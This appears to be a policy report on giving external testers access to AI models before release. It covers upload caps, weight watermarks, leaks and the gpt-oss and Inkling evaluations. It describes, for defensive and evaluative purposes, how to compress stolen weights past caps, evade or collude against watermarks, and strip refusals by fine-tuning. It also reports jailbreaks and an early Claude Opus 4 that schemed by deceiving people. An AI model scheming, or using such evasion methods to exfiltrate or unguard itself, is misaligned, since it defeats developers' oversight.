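| Room at the developer's offices | The developer's staff, or a tester who gets a storage device past the checks | All, during the visit; the developer could see the questions | Travel, escorts and a machine set aside | Common in other industries, few public examples in AI |

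By default, testers of a closed model should work on the developer's servers. Having them work in a secure room is worth the trouble when they need access to model internals that the developer has no tools to provide remotely. Giving testers a copy of the weights is easier to justify if the developer will publish the weights within weeks, but the copy should not be a helpful-only version.

### The RUSI study

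Hurel and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to match kinds of access to kinds of risk. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including developers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy researchers. The study, which Google supported, covers only tests of closed models by companies and independent researchers.

They identified seven risks. Two concern copying a model, either by stealing it (which they define to include distillation) or by learning enough about its training to rebuild it. In two others, an attacker alters the model or gets around its safeguards. The remaining three are accidental exposure, stolen logins, and access that stays open after the test has ended. An eighth column in their matrix, weaponisation, covers the harm that can follow from the others.

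A rating of "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks an unrated combination.

| What the tester can reach | Theft | Rebuilding | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Lingering access | Weaponisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
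| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | – |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – | Low |
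| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High | – |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, and that even plain prompts carry some risk. Their ratings are expert opinion supported by research and a few public incidents. They describe the ratings as indicative and hope to replace them with data as developers and evaluators report what goes wrong.

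The matrix is less helpful for deciding whether to hand over weights. Its row for reading internals gives the same "high" for theft to a tester who requests activations through an interface and one who can read the weight file itself. The first tester would have to break into a server to get the file, while the second could copy it directly. A developer that overlooked this difference might refuse hosted access to internals for no good reason.

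They also list technical, procedural and contractual controls for seven of the eight columns, and mark who is responsible for each group. Developers alone are responsible for all seven groups of technical controls, such as enclaves, environments that block exports and logins that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators share all seven groups of contractual controls, such as breach notices and promises to destroy data, and six of the seven groups of procedural controls, such as staff screening and security training. Developers alone handle the seventh, the procedures against rebuilding, which include reviewing testers' queries for suspicious patterns.

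That division makes sense if the developer runs the machines. If the tester runs a copy on its own machines, the developer can't turn on two-factor logins or block exports there, so the two sides would have to reassign most of the technical controls in their agreement. The list also has no row for altering the model, the main reason changing internals rates so badly. Fine-tuning in an isolated environment, which Hurel and colleagues list under safeguards, would cover part of this gap.

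The recommended controls prominently include enclaves, which Google sells through its cloud business. The advice is still reasonable, since independent researchers also recommend enclaves.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

For hosted tests, a cheaper variant of blocking exports is to cap the amount of data that can leave the developer's machines. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are very large files, unlike most secrets that companies protect. With a low enough cap, even an attacker who had completely taken over the servers might be unable to get the weights out. According to a summary by Rinberg and co-authors, Anthropic has adopted such limits.

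A model with 405 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 810 GB, or 6.48 trillion bits. Copying it out takes 1.8 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second and 7.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

Those extra days give the developer time to notice the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues model this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) by assuming a fixed chance of detection each day. At 10% a day, a thief who needs 1.8 hours goes unnoticed 99% of the time, and one who needs 7.5 days goes unnoticed about 45% of the time (0.9^7.5 ≈ 0.45). The 10% is only an illustration, and slowing the connection doesn't help a company that never monitors its traffic.

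A cap on the total amount of data leaving a data centre limits theft even if nobody notices it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can steal more than 10 GB. A tight cap would disrupt normal service for a company with millions of customers, but a testing team needs very little data. A million words of English text take up about 6 MB. If the developer allowed testers 1 GB a day, they would have more text than they could ever read, and the 810 GB file would take over two years to leave.

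Tests of a model's internals use up the allowance much faster. For each token, Llama 3.1 405B computes 16,384 numbers at each of its 126 layers. At two bytes per number, the activations for about 200,000 tokens would take up as much space as the weights. A developer that limits traffic therefore has to let testers analyse activations on its servers and take away only the conclusions. Another reason to keep raw activations there is that, from the outside, a large file of them looks much like a piece of the weights.

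The main weakness of a cap is that thieves can shrink the file, and many models are small to begin with:

| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion weights at 16 bits | 810 GB | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days | 810 days |
| The same, quantised to 4 bits | About 203 GB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 203 days |
| The same, compressed 16 times | About 51 GB | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 51 days |
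| gpt-oss-120b as published | About 65 GB | 9 minutes | 14 hours | 65 days |
| 8 billion weights at 16 bits | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours | 16 days |
| The same, quantised to 4 bits | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 4 days |

The sixteenfold compression comes from Brown and colleagues. They reasoned that a thief, unlike a company serving customers, doesn't need the model to run while compressed and can repair it afterwards with some further training. On Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, they reached this ratio with a 1.6% loss in accuracy on a general-knowledge test. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training.

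They estimate that thieves could compress the weights up to 100 times, which would cancel out the benefit of the slower connection in the example. That figure is less certain because it rests partly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than testing the repaired models.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that a developer could compress the answers it sends out and lower the cap on outgoing data further, because ordinary text compresses very well and weights usually compress less. It also suggests having the most capable models give only tiny answers to a weaker model, which would then write the full text for the customer. This wouldn't suit testers, because they need to read the stronger model's own words.

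With outgoing data capped at 1 GB a day, at most 28 GB could leave during a four-week test. That would protect the 405-billion-weight model even if a thief compressed it 16-fold, but not if they compressed it 100-fold. It wouldn't protect the 8-billion-weight model at all. No cap would stop someone from carrying a small model out of the building on a memory stick. For models of that size, the developer has to keep the test machine offline, control physical access to it, and mark each copy so that a leak can be traced.

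## Marking each copy so that a leak can be traced

The person who leaked LLaMA left a personal download link in the torrent, and Meta could probably match it to its list of approved applicants. A more careful leaker would have deleted the link. Developers can make this kind of evidence harder to remove by hiding a different mark in each recipient's copy of the weights, so that a leaked copy carries the mark of the person who received it.

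A mark helps the developer find out whose copy leaked, which it needs to know before it can enforce an agreement. The mark doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. With hosted access, testers have no file to mark, but a developer could still mark the copies on its own servers. If a file turned up online, the mark would show whether it came from those servers or from a tester.

Researchers use the words "watermark" and "fingerprint" loosely. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) treats marks in the weights as one kind of fingerprint. Here, a watermark is anything a developer adds to a copy to recognise it later.

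### Hiding a code in the weights

Changing thousands of weights very slightly makes almost no difference to a model's answers. To hide one bit of a code, the developer can choose some weights at random and move each one slightly up or down, keeping both the choice of weights and the pattern of changes secret. Reversing the pattern encodes the opposite bit. Nobody can spot the change in a single weight, because ordinary weights vary by much more than the change, but the developer knows the pattern and can add up the evidence from all the chosen weights.

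Brown and colleagues tried this on one layer of a language model. They changed each of R chosen weights by 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights in the layer. With 10,000 chosen weights, each one moves by 6% of σ. When the developer averages those weights according to its pattern, chance alone would typically give about σ/√R, or 1% of σ, so the mark is six times as large as the noise.

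Computing the mark took 0.1 seconds on one data-centre graphics processor. Brown and colleagues also used a batch of text to calculate the direction in which training would push the layer's weights, and kept the mark at right angles to it. The mark stayed readable through fine-tuning, but they tested only one layer and assumed that others would behave the same way.

A recipient can also reorder the units inside a layer without changing the model's answers. This moves the weights, so a developer that looks for its mark at fixed positions will not find it. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by calculating each user's mark from quantities that reordering does not change, and its method needs no retraining.

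Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) ran the most extensive recent tests in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. Their method marks models that are divided into experts, such as gpt-oss, by changing which experts the model picks when a prompt begins with a secret string.

The developer first trains a set of small add-ons to the weights, one for each possible symbol at each position in a code. A code with 16 positions and 4 possible symbols needs 64 add-ons, which can be combined to make more than four billion codes. To make a recipient's copy, the developer adds the 16 that match that recipient's code, with no further training.

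The developer can read the code in several ways. If it has the leaked file, it can look for the add-ons in the weights, or run the model and see which experts activate. If the model is running behind someone else's website, the developer can send the secret strings and compare the answers with those expected from each add-on.

### Secret prompts

Developers can also train a model to give particular answers to secret prompts. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that look like ordinary questions and paired each with a sensible but unlikely next word. The original model gave these words an average probability of 1.4%. The researchers trained 24,576 such pairs into Llama 3.1 8B without noticeably harming the model, and a developer could give each recipient a different set. The pairs survived ordinary fine-tuning better than those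 of two earlier methods.

A model from another company might give some of the secret answers by chance. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues pick each answer at random from *k* candidates, so an unrelated model has at most a 1 in *k* chance of giving the right one. With *k* = 3 and 100 prompts, it should get at most about 33 right on average. If the developer claims a match only when at least 60 are right, the chance of a false alarm is below one in a million by their formula.

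A developer needs many prompts because each may work only once. The people running the leaked model can see the prompts it receives and can block one after the developer has used it as evidence.

This method could confuse testers. Attackers also plant hidden behaviour by training a model to respond in a special way to a secret prompt, and testers may be looking for such behaviour. The developer should tell them that their copy is marked, without revealing the prompts.

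### Comparing two models

Sometimes a developer can recognise its model without having marked it. One method, HuRef, compares the weights of two models, and another, REEF, compares the activations they compute for the same text. Outsiders can also compare the models' answers, as they did in 2024 when they found that Llama3-V derived from another developer's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, public scrutiny eventually led to Llama3-V's withdrawal.

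These comparisons can establish which model leaked, but if every recipient had the same file, they can't show whose copy it was. In *EverTracer* (2025), the developer trains the model on secret texts and later tests whether a suspect model assigns them unusually high probability. The test requires access to word probabilities, which many services don't show. A developer could trace a leak to a recipient by training each recipient's copy on different texts.

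### A worked example

Suppose a developer sends a model to 100 recipients and hides a different random 64-bit code in each copy. One copy leaks, and someone has altered it enough that the developer misreads a tenth of the bits. The developer compares the code it reads with its list and accuses a recipient only if it differs from that recipient's code in at most 12 bits.

The true source's code will differ in 6.4 places on average. In about 1% of leaks it will differ in more than 12 places, so the developer would miss the source.

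An innocent recipient's code is unrelated to the leaked one, so each bit agrees half the time and about 32 bits should differ. The chance that 12 or fewer differ is about 2.3 in ten million. With 99 innocent recipients, the chance that any of their codes matches this closely is about 1 in 44,000.

The developer could set a limit other than 12 errors. If it allowed 20, it would almost never miss the source, but there would be about a one in six chance that at least one innocent recipient also matched. Before accusing anyone, it would have to check whether another code was closer.

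The result also depends on how badly the alterations damage the mark. If the developer misreads 30% of the bits instead of 10%, the 12-error rule finds the source only about 3% of the time. A longer code would help. With 256 bits and up to 90 errors allowed, the developer would find the source about 97% of the time at the same 30% misread rate, and a particular innocent recipient would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of matching.

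### How well marks survive changes

Liu and colleagues measured how many code positions they could still read after altering the marked copies. They tested five models with up to about 30 billion weights.

| Change to the copy | Reading the weights | Watching which experts the model uses | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | At least 98.8% |
| Quantising to 4 bits | At least 95% | Little affected | At least 84.4% |
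| Removing the least-used 25% of experts in the marked layers | 100% | 69–77% | At least 71% |
| 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning | Not reported | At least 98% | 100% |

Reading the code from the weights worked best, and it still worked after two common quantisation methods, even at 2 bits, where the model was no longer usable. Reading it from the model's answers alone was less reliable after quantisation. Assuming that a tenth of the code is misread is therefore pessimistic for a developer that has the leaked file, but could be optimistic for one that can only send prompts to a quantised copy.

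The fine-tuning test was mild, since it used about 600 examples and left the experts unchanged. A determined person could run far more steps for little money. The mark also survived when Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning by someone who knew how the method worked but had to guess the secret strings.

Marking can lower a model's test scores. On four sets of questions, the marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but a few did much worse. Moonlight, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 55.8% to 49.9% on a coding test. A tester measuring dangerous abilities on such a copy could underestimate them, so the developer should run the same tests on marked and unmarked versions before sending out any copies.

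Hobbyists also commonly merge models, blending the weights of two to combine their strengths. *EverTracer* reported that its mark was robust to both merging and pruning (removing parts of the model). It added that nobody had systematically studied attacks meant to erase the memorised texts.

Determined attackers have often defeated prompt-based marks. Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten methods, taking the role of a hostile company running the model. They avoided detection every time on eight methods while keeping the model useful, and succeeded 94% and 65% of the time on the other two.

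Attacks that evade a prompt test matter less when the leaked file is public, because the developer can download the model and run it on its own machines, where nobody else controls what goes in or comes out. In all the known leaks through recipients, the file was public. Evasion is more of a concern when a company quietly uses a stolen model in its own product.

### Recipients who compare copies

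Two recipients can compare their files and see where they differ. In the example with 64-bit codes, their codes would agree in about 32 bits, and the comparison could reveal where the other bits are stored. If they set those bits at random in the copy they leak, its code would differ from each of theirs in about 16 places. Even if the developer read every bit correctly, the leaked code would match each recipient's code only about 16% of the time under the 12-error rule.

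Liu and colleagues use Tardos codes to make it harder for colluding recipients to avoid being traced. For each position in the code, the developer randomly sets how common each symbol will be, then assigns symbols to recipients at those rates. Colluders can't easily produce a symbol that none of them has, so the leaked code tends to share more rare symbols with their codes than with an innocent recipient's.

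In the test, the colluders averaged the weights of their copies, which weakens the add-ons without hiding them. If two of five colluders have a certain add-on, it shows up at two fifths of its normal strength, and the developer looks for a group of recipients whose codes would produce the pattern. The table gives the largest group from which the method always identified at least one member.

| Code | Add-ons to train | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
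|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 32 | 8 | 3 | None |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 64 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 128 | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 192 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

"None" means that even two colluders sometimes escaped. The figure of 100 for 100 recipients is less impressive than it looks, because all the recipients colluded and any accusation would be correct. When the evidence was ambiguous, the method accused nobody. A testing programme with ten or twenty recipients would be easier to protect than any of these, and independent testing firms have little reason to collude.

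*BlackCATT* (2026) covers small image-recognition models that several organisations train together. The usual trained-in marks identified a single leaker but failed when participants combined their copies. Marks trained to handle combined copies would probably still trace groups of three or four.

Another defence is to give recipients some secret prompts in common. If colluders keep only the answers on which their copies agree, the shared prompts still work and show which copies they had. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) recommends that every pair of copies share at least two. If no prompt is in more than two copies, N copies need at least N(N−1) prompts. For 100 recipients, that is 9,900 prompts, with 198 in each copy. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put far more than 198 into one model. They also tested three colluders and reported almost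 perfect detection with more than 2,048 prompts.

### When no mark matches

If someone has erased the mark completely, the developer reads random bits. In the example, those bits would almost certainly match no recipient's mark, which at least protects innocent recipients from being blamed.

If a leaked file has no mark, a tester may have removed it, or the file may have come from an unmarked copy on the developer's own servers or from a distribution partner. To rule out those other sources, the developer needs to mark every copy that leaves the training machines, including the ones its own staff use. The version that leaked can then narrow the search, for example if only two testers received the helpful-only version. Download records and the list of people with access may narrow it further.

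Publishing the model makes some marks easier to remove. Liu and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the unmarked weights secret, because anyone with both versions can find the mark by subtracting one from the other. A developer that plans to publish the weights can therefore rely on such a mark mainly to trace leaks that happen before the release.

A match is also limited as evidence because, like the link in the LLaMA torrent, it identifies a copy and not the person who posted it. The accused tester could also object that the developer wrote all the codes and could have put any mark on a copy. To answer this, the developer could give an independent party an encrypted list of the codes before sending out the weights, so that nobody could change the list afterwards.

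### What identified miqu

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the leaked copy of miqu was watermarked. He didn't say that the mark led Mistral to the customer whose copy leaked, which would have made this the best real example of tracing a leak. Mistral doesn't appear to have explained what the mark was, whether each customer had a different one, or whether anyone read it.

The company could have found the source without using a mark. It had only a few early customers, so it may have recognised a version it had sent to just one of them, or the customer may have admitted the leak. Liu and colleagues mention the leak as a reason to mark copies, but do not cite it as a case where marking worked.

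The public also identified miqu without relying on a watermark. Its name and prompt format were clues, and VentureBeat reported that it came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, which made a hobbyist project less likely. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on miqu's Hugging Face page, a user mentioned a "general suspicion" that it was a quantised internal Mistral model. The post also cited Mensch's confirmation, but the suspicion came first.

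Many people went further and decided that it was Mistral Medium, the company's best closed model. Second State, a software company, made this claim in the title of its blog post *Run the leaked Mistral Medium, miqu-1-70b. Easy!* (2024) and said that many readers took Mensch's post as a subtle confirmation. Mensch had only called the leaked model an old one retrained from Llama 2. The users were right about the company, but they had no proof of the exact model, and none of their clues pointed to a customer.

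The clues were also easy to fake, since anyone can choose a suggestive name and copy a prompt format. They correctly pointed to Mistral, but someone could use the same kind of evidence in a hoax.

### Numbat

In November 2026, a Hugging Face user called burner22 posted "numbat" and presented it as an unfinished version of Anthropic's next large model. Others called it a fake. burner22 described it as having about 14 trillion weights in 772 files, totalling 7.72 TB. The page recorded 5,846 downloads in a month.

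The first argument in the description's "Why believe this?" section is that a comment in leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had mentioned "numbat" in March 2026, but by November anyone could have known the name. The second is that the model's structure matches what people would expect from Anthropic, but a forger would aim for that too.

The remaining arguments are that the numbers follow the rules of their format and that the file sizes add up. A program that fills files with random numbers in the correct format could pass both checks.

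The size displayed on Hugging Face doesn't show whether the weights are real. It was 6.8 trillion, about half of what burner22 claimed, but this is probably because the format packs two weights into each byte and the site counted the bytes. More importantly, the site works out a model's size from the short descriptions at the start of its files and never reads the weights themselves. *vacuum-16t*, a joke upload with no content, uses this to appear to have 16.5 trillion weights.

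Nobody seems to have published a test that settles whether Numbat is genuine, and Anthropic is not known to have confirmed it. Running the whole model would take at least 97 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, just to hold its 7.72 TB. Examining a few of the files would take far less hardware. In a trained model, for example, the numbers that represent related words resemble each other, while random numbers would not. A forger could pass this check by copying weights from a published model, but comparing the files with well-known open-weight models might expose the copying.

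Passing these tests would show that the files came from a trained model, but the model could be another company's. Anthropic could quickly check whether it was its own by comparing a file with its records. It may prefer not to say publicly, because if it denied every false leak, its silence about a real one would confirm the leak.

So far, the evidence for Numbat is weak, and it seems more likely to be a fake. Opening such a file to check it can also be risky, because one of the loading methods burner22 suggests runs code supplied with the model on the user's computer. There is no evidence that this code is harmful, but a supposed leak would be an effective way to spread malware.

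## Running the tests and acting on the results before release

Testers usually get an account or a marked copy between a few days and a few weeks before the launch. The developer has whatever time is left after testing to act on their findings. If it plans to publish the weights, this is its last chance to correct the weights.

### How long testers get

Charnock and colleagues reviewed the testing periods that developers and evaluators had made public by January 2026. Their scale runs from no access before release to more than 20 business days, but no leading company seemed to have given outsiders more than 20. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU code's minimum of 20 business days is about as long as the 30 days the American framework allows for government tests of closed models.

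In one to three weeks, testers can run existing benchmarks, try known ways of getting around refusals and find obvious weaknesses. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build software that lets the model use tools on long tasks, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. So a good result after a week mainly shows that the model passed the tests its evaluators already had.

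SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran four sets of written questions and two sets of practical computer tasks, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. The model beat nearly every human expert who had taken the written tests. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. It could conclude little from one set of protein-design tasks because the model kept refusing them. OpenAI had switched off its separate biology filter, but the model's own refusals evidently remained. A helpful-only version would have solved that problem, but an extra week of testing probably wouldn't have.

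Testers can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research made no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Scheming research*, its page listing assessments of new models.

A longer testing period also has a drawback for testers. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a good deal in 20 business days, so the version tested may differ from the one customers get. OpenAI dealt with this for GPT-5.6 Sol by sending testers several versions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, its published results are for the version that OpenAI described as representative of the launch. Developers could reasonably start the slow work on an early version and leave a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

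Charnock and colleagues say a developer that can't give external testers enough time can partly make up for it by giving them deeper access, such as letting them see the model's word probabilities.

### Changes to closed models

Outside tests have led to changes in closed models, even at short notice. FAR.AI got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the weakness before release, according to FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. The UK AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5 in six hours, a single method that defeats the safeguards for many different requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI says it has dealt with the jailbreak.

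A company that runs the model itself can fix its filters in days, but better filters do little for an open-weight model because people can run it without them.

In another case, Anthropic changed the model itself after Apollo Research advised it not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. That version schemed too readily, meaning that it deceived people to pursue its own goals. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares it with the version Anthropic released. The released model schemed half as often when testers gave it no particular goal, but about as often when they pushed it strongly towards one. Apollo was later unsure whether its advice had been too cautious. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement was due to that advice, since Anthropic might have made the same changes anyway.

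### The tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to something "unexpected and quite amazing" that his researchers had done, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman announced a second delay, writing that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him explaining that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point, writing "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder's *OpenAI will debut an open-weight LLM soon and launch a browser* (2025)). OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late and four days after accidentally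 exposing the repositories.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the worst that an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The researchers imagined a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a similar model from scratch. They then acted as that team, using a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model.

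They first removed the model's refusals by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. In this case, they gave high scores for complying with unsafe requests. Afterward, the model refused almost nothing and kept its general ability.

They then trained it further in two dangerous subjects. For biology, they gave it a web browser and expert data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges and blocked the websites that publish the solutions.

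They compared the result mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger level, and with the best open-weight models of the time:

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against models anyone could download |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure laboratory knowledge | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
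| Long questions about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all of them |
| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

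Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially. The main evidence against this conclusion is that even the ordinary gpt-oss did clearly better than its open rivals on unpublished protocols. But nobody had fine-tuned the rival models for biology, which probably made them look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands.

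In the hacking tests, extra training barely helped, and the model mostly failed through poor general habits, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach. It had a browser but didn't use it in 74% of attempts. An attacker could still make up for a weak model by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 tries per challenge. An attacker could make that many tries when searching public code for flaws, but probably not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

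They acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they didn't put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outsiders to check the method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. They received an early draft of the paper, a description of the fine-tuning data and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an existing OpenAI model that had been through similar fine-tuning. They also had an hour to question the researchers.

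OpenAI limited METR's review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or the attempts to bring out dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days (METR, 2025). OpenAI did not ask METR to consider whether to release the weights or what a better-funded attacker might do. For example, the review did not cover the possibility that a biology start-up would do major retraining for its own purposes and then publish the result.

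The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counted nine of METR's as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight, probably because METR considered one only partly addressed.

The most useful recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests models on errors in published protocols. METR had noticed that o3 already beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on this one, so OpenAI's judgement that models like o3 and gpt-oss were below "High" depended heavily on it. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to use fine-tuning data that resembled it more closely.

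OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models, so it corrected the test and retested them all. It also added the protocols with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data. To check the same skill another way, it included a new test based on 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and never put online. Every model, including the fine-tuned gpt-oss, scored below the expert threshold of 36.4% on this test. This supported OpenAI's conclusion, though it was also the test on which gpt-oss was clearly ahead of other open models.

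OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts and pick the best in every test, which OpenAI expected to add little. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. The third was to measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused questions in most of these tests, so the comparison would show little.

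The reviewers made the least progress on the danger threshold itself. METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for "High". OpenAI first said it makes such decisions through a "holistic process", then said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, fixed in advance, but did not share them. METR could therefore check whether OpenAI had measured the model properly, but not how close the model came to the threshold. As with GPT-5, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

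### The tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion weights, far more than gpt-oss, and accepts images and audio as well as text. The same day, the company previewed Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion weights, but held those weights back until it had finished testing them (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)). It released them on 30 July.

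Inkling-Small needed its own tests. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), it beat Inkling on several coding and science benchmarks, and a compressed version runs on one very powerful graphics processor, while Inkling needs at least four. More people could therefore use it, for helpful or harmful purposes.

Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, such as requests that break Thinking Machines' rules for the model. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

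Thinking Machines says that none of the four found abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open-weight models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than theirs. It published no test scores and did not say how long the testers had. Apollo's page of assessments includes GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same month, but not Inkling. Willison (2026) wrote in a short blog post, *Inkling*, that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. Outsiders can check far less here than they could for gpt-oss.

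Thinking Machines' own tests covered dangerous knowledge, ordinary misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The company paired the harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones to see whether the model refused too much. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play or phrased indirectly, and advises businesses to add their own filters.

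Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. These versions did no better than existing open-weight models. The company does not describe training them further in biology or hacking, as OpenAI had done, so its worst-case test was less demanding. The difference may be modest, because Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their biology model came from removing refusals and adding the browser. But they tested a different model, and a skilled attacker might get more out of Inkling than Thinking Machines did.

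The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk to what other open-weight models already posed.

### Whether the testers held the weights

Neither developer has said that it gave its outside testers the weights.

| Release | Outsider | Work | What the outsider is known to have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | METR | Reviewed the fine-tuning method | Documents, transcripts and a meeting |
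| gpt-oss | Daniel Kang | Reviewed the fine-tuning method | The same |
| gpt-oss | SecureBio | Reviewed the method and tested the model | The same, and some way of testing the fine-tuned version |
| Inkling | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research | Tested the model | "Early access" of an unspecified kind |

SecureBio almost certainly worked on versions that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI said it was not releasing the fine-tuned versions, and they were the kind of copy a developer should be most reluctant to send out. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune models without holding the weights. Its testers could have used Tinker, but the company hasn't said that they did.

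It is also unclear whether any outsider fine-tuned either model before release. This matters more than who held the weights, because hosted fine-tuning would have been enough to test whether the safeguards last. OpenAI's reviewers could suggest improvements to its attack but are not reported to have run their own. FAR.AI may have fine-tuned Inkling, since it was studying dangerous abilities, but nothing published confirms this. The public is therefore relying mainly on the developers' own work for the most important test of an open-weight model.

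### The choices after a bad result

If the tests go badly, the developer can delay the release, train the model further, remove dangerous material from the training data, offer the model through an interface first, or decide not to publish it.

Delaying the release is the easiest choice, and it is worthwhile if the testers need more time to understand a worrying result. A delay doesn't change the model, but Thinking Machines argues that the model can become less risky as defences improve. Companies might use the time to patch their software, for example, particularly if the developer gives them early access to the model.

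Further training can fix faults that affect ordinary users. If Handshake AI had found that Inkling gave bad answers to people considering suicide, Thinking Machines could have trained it to respond better, and most users would have received the improved model. Further training protects poorly against deliberate misuse, because fine-tuning can undo it.

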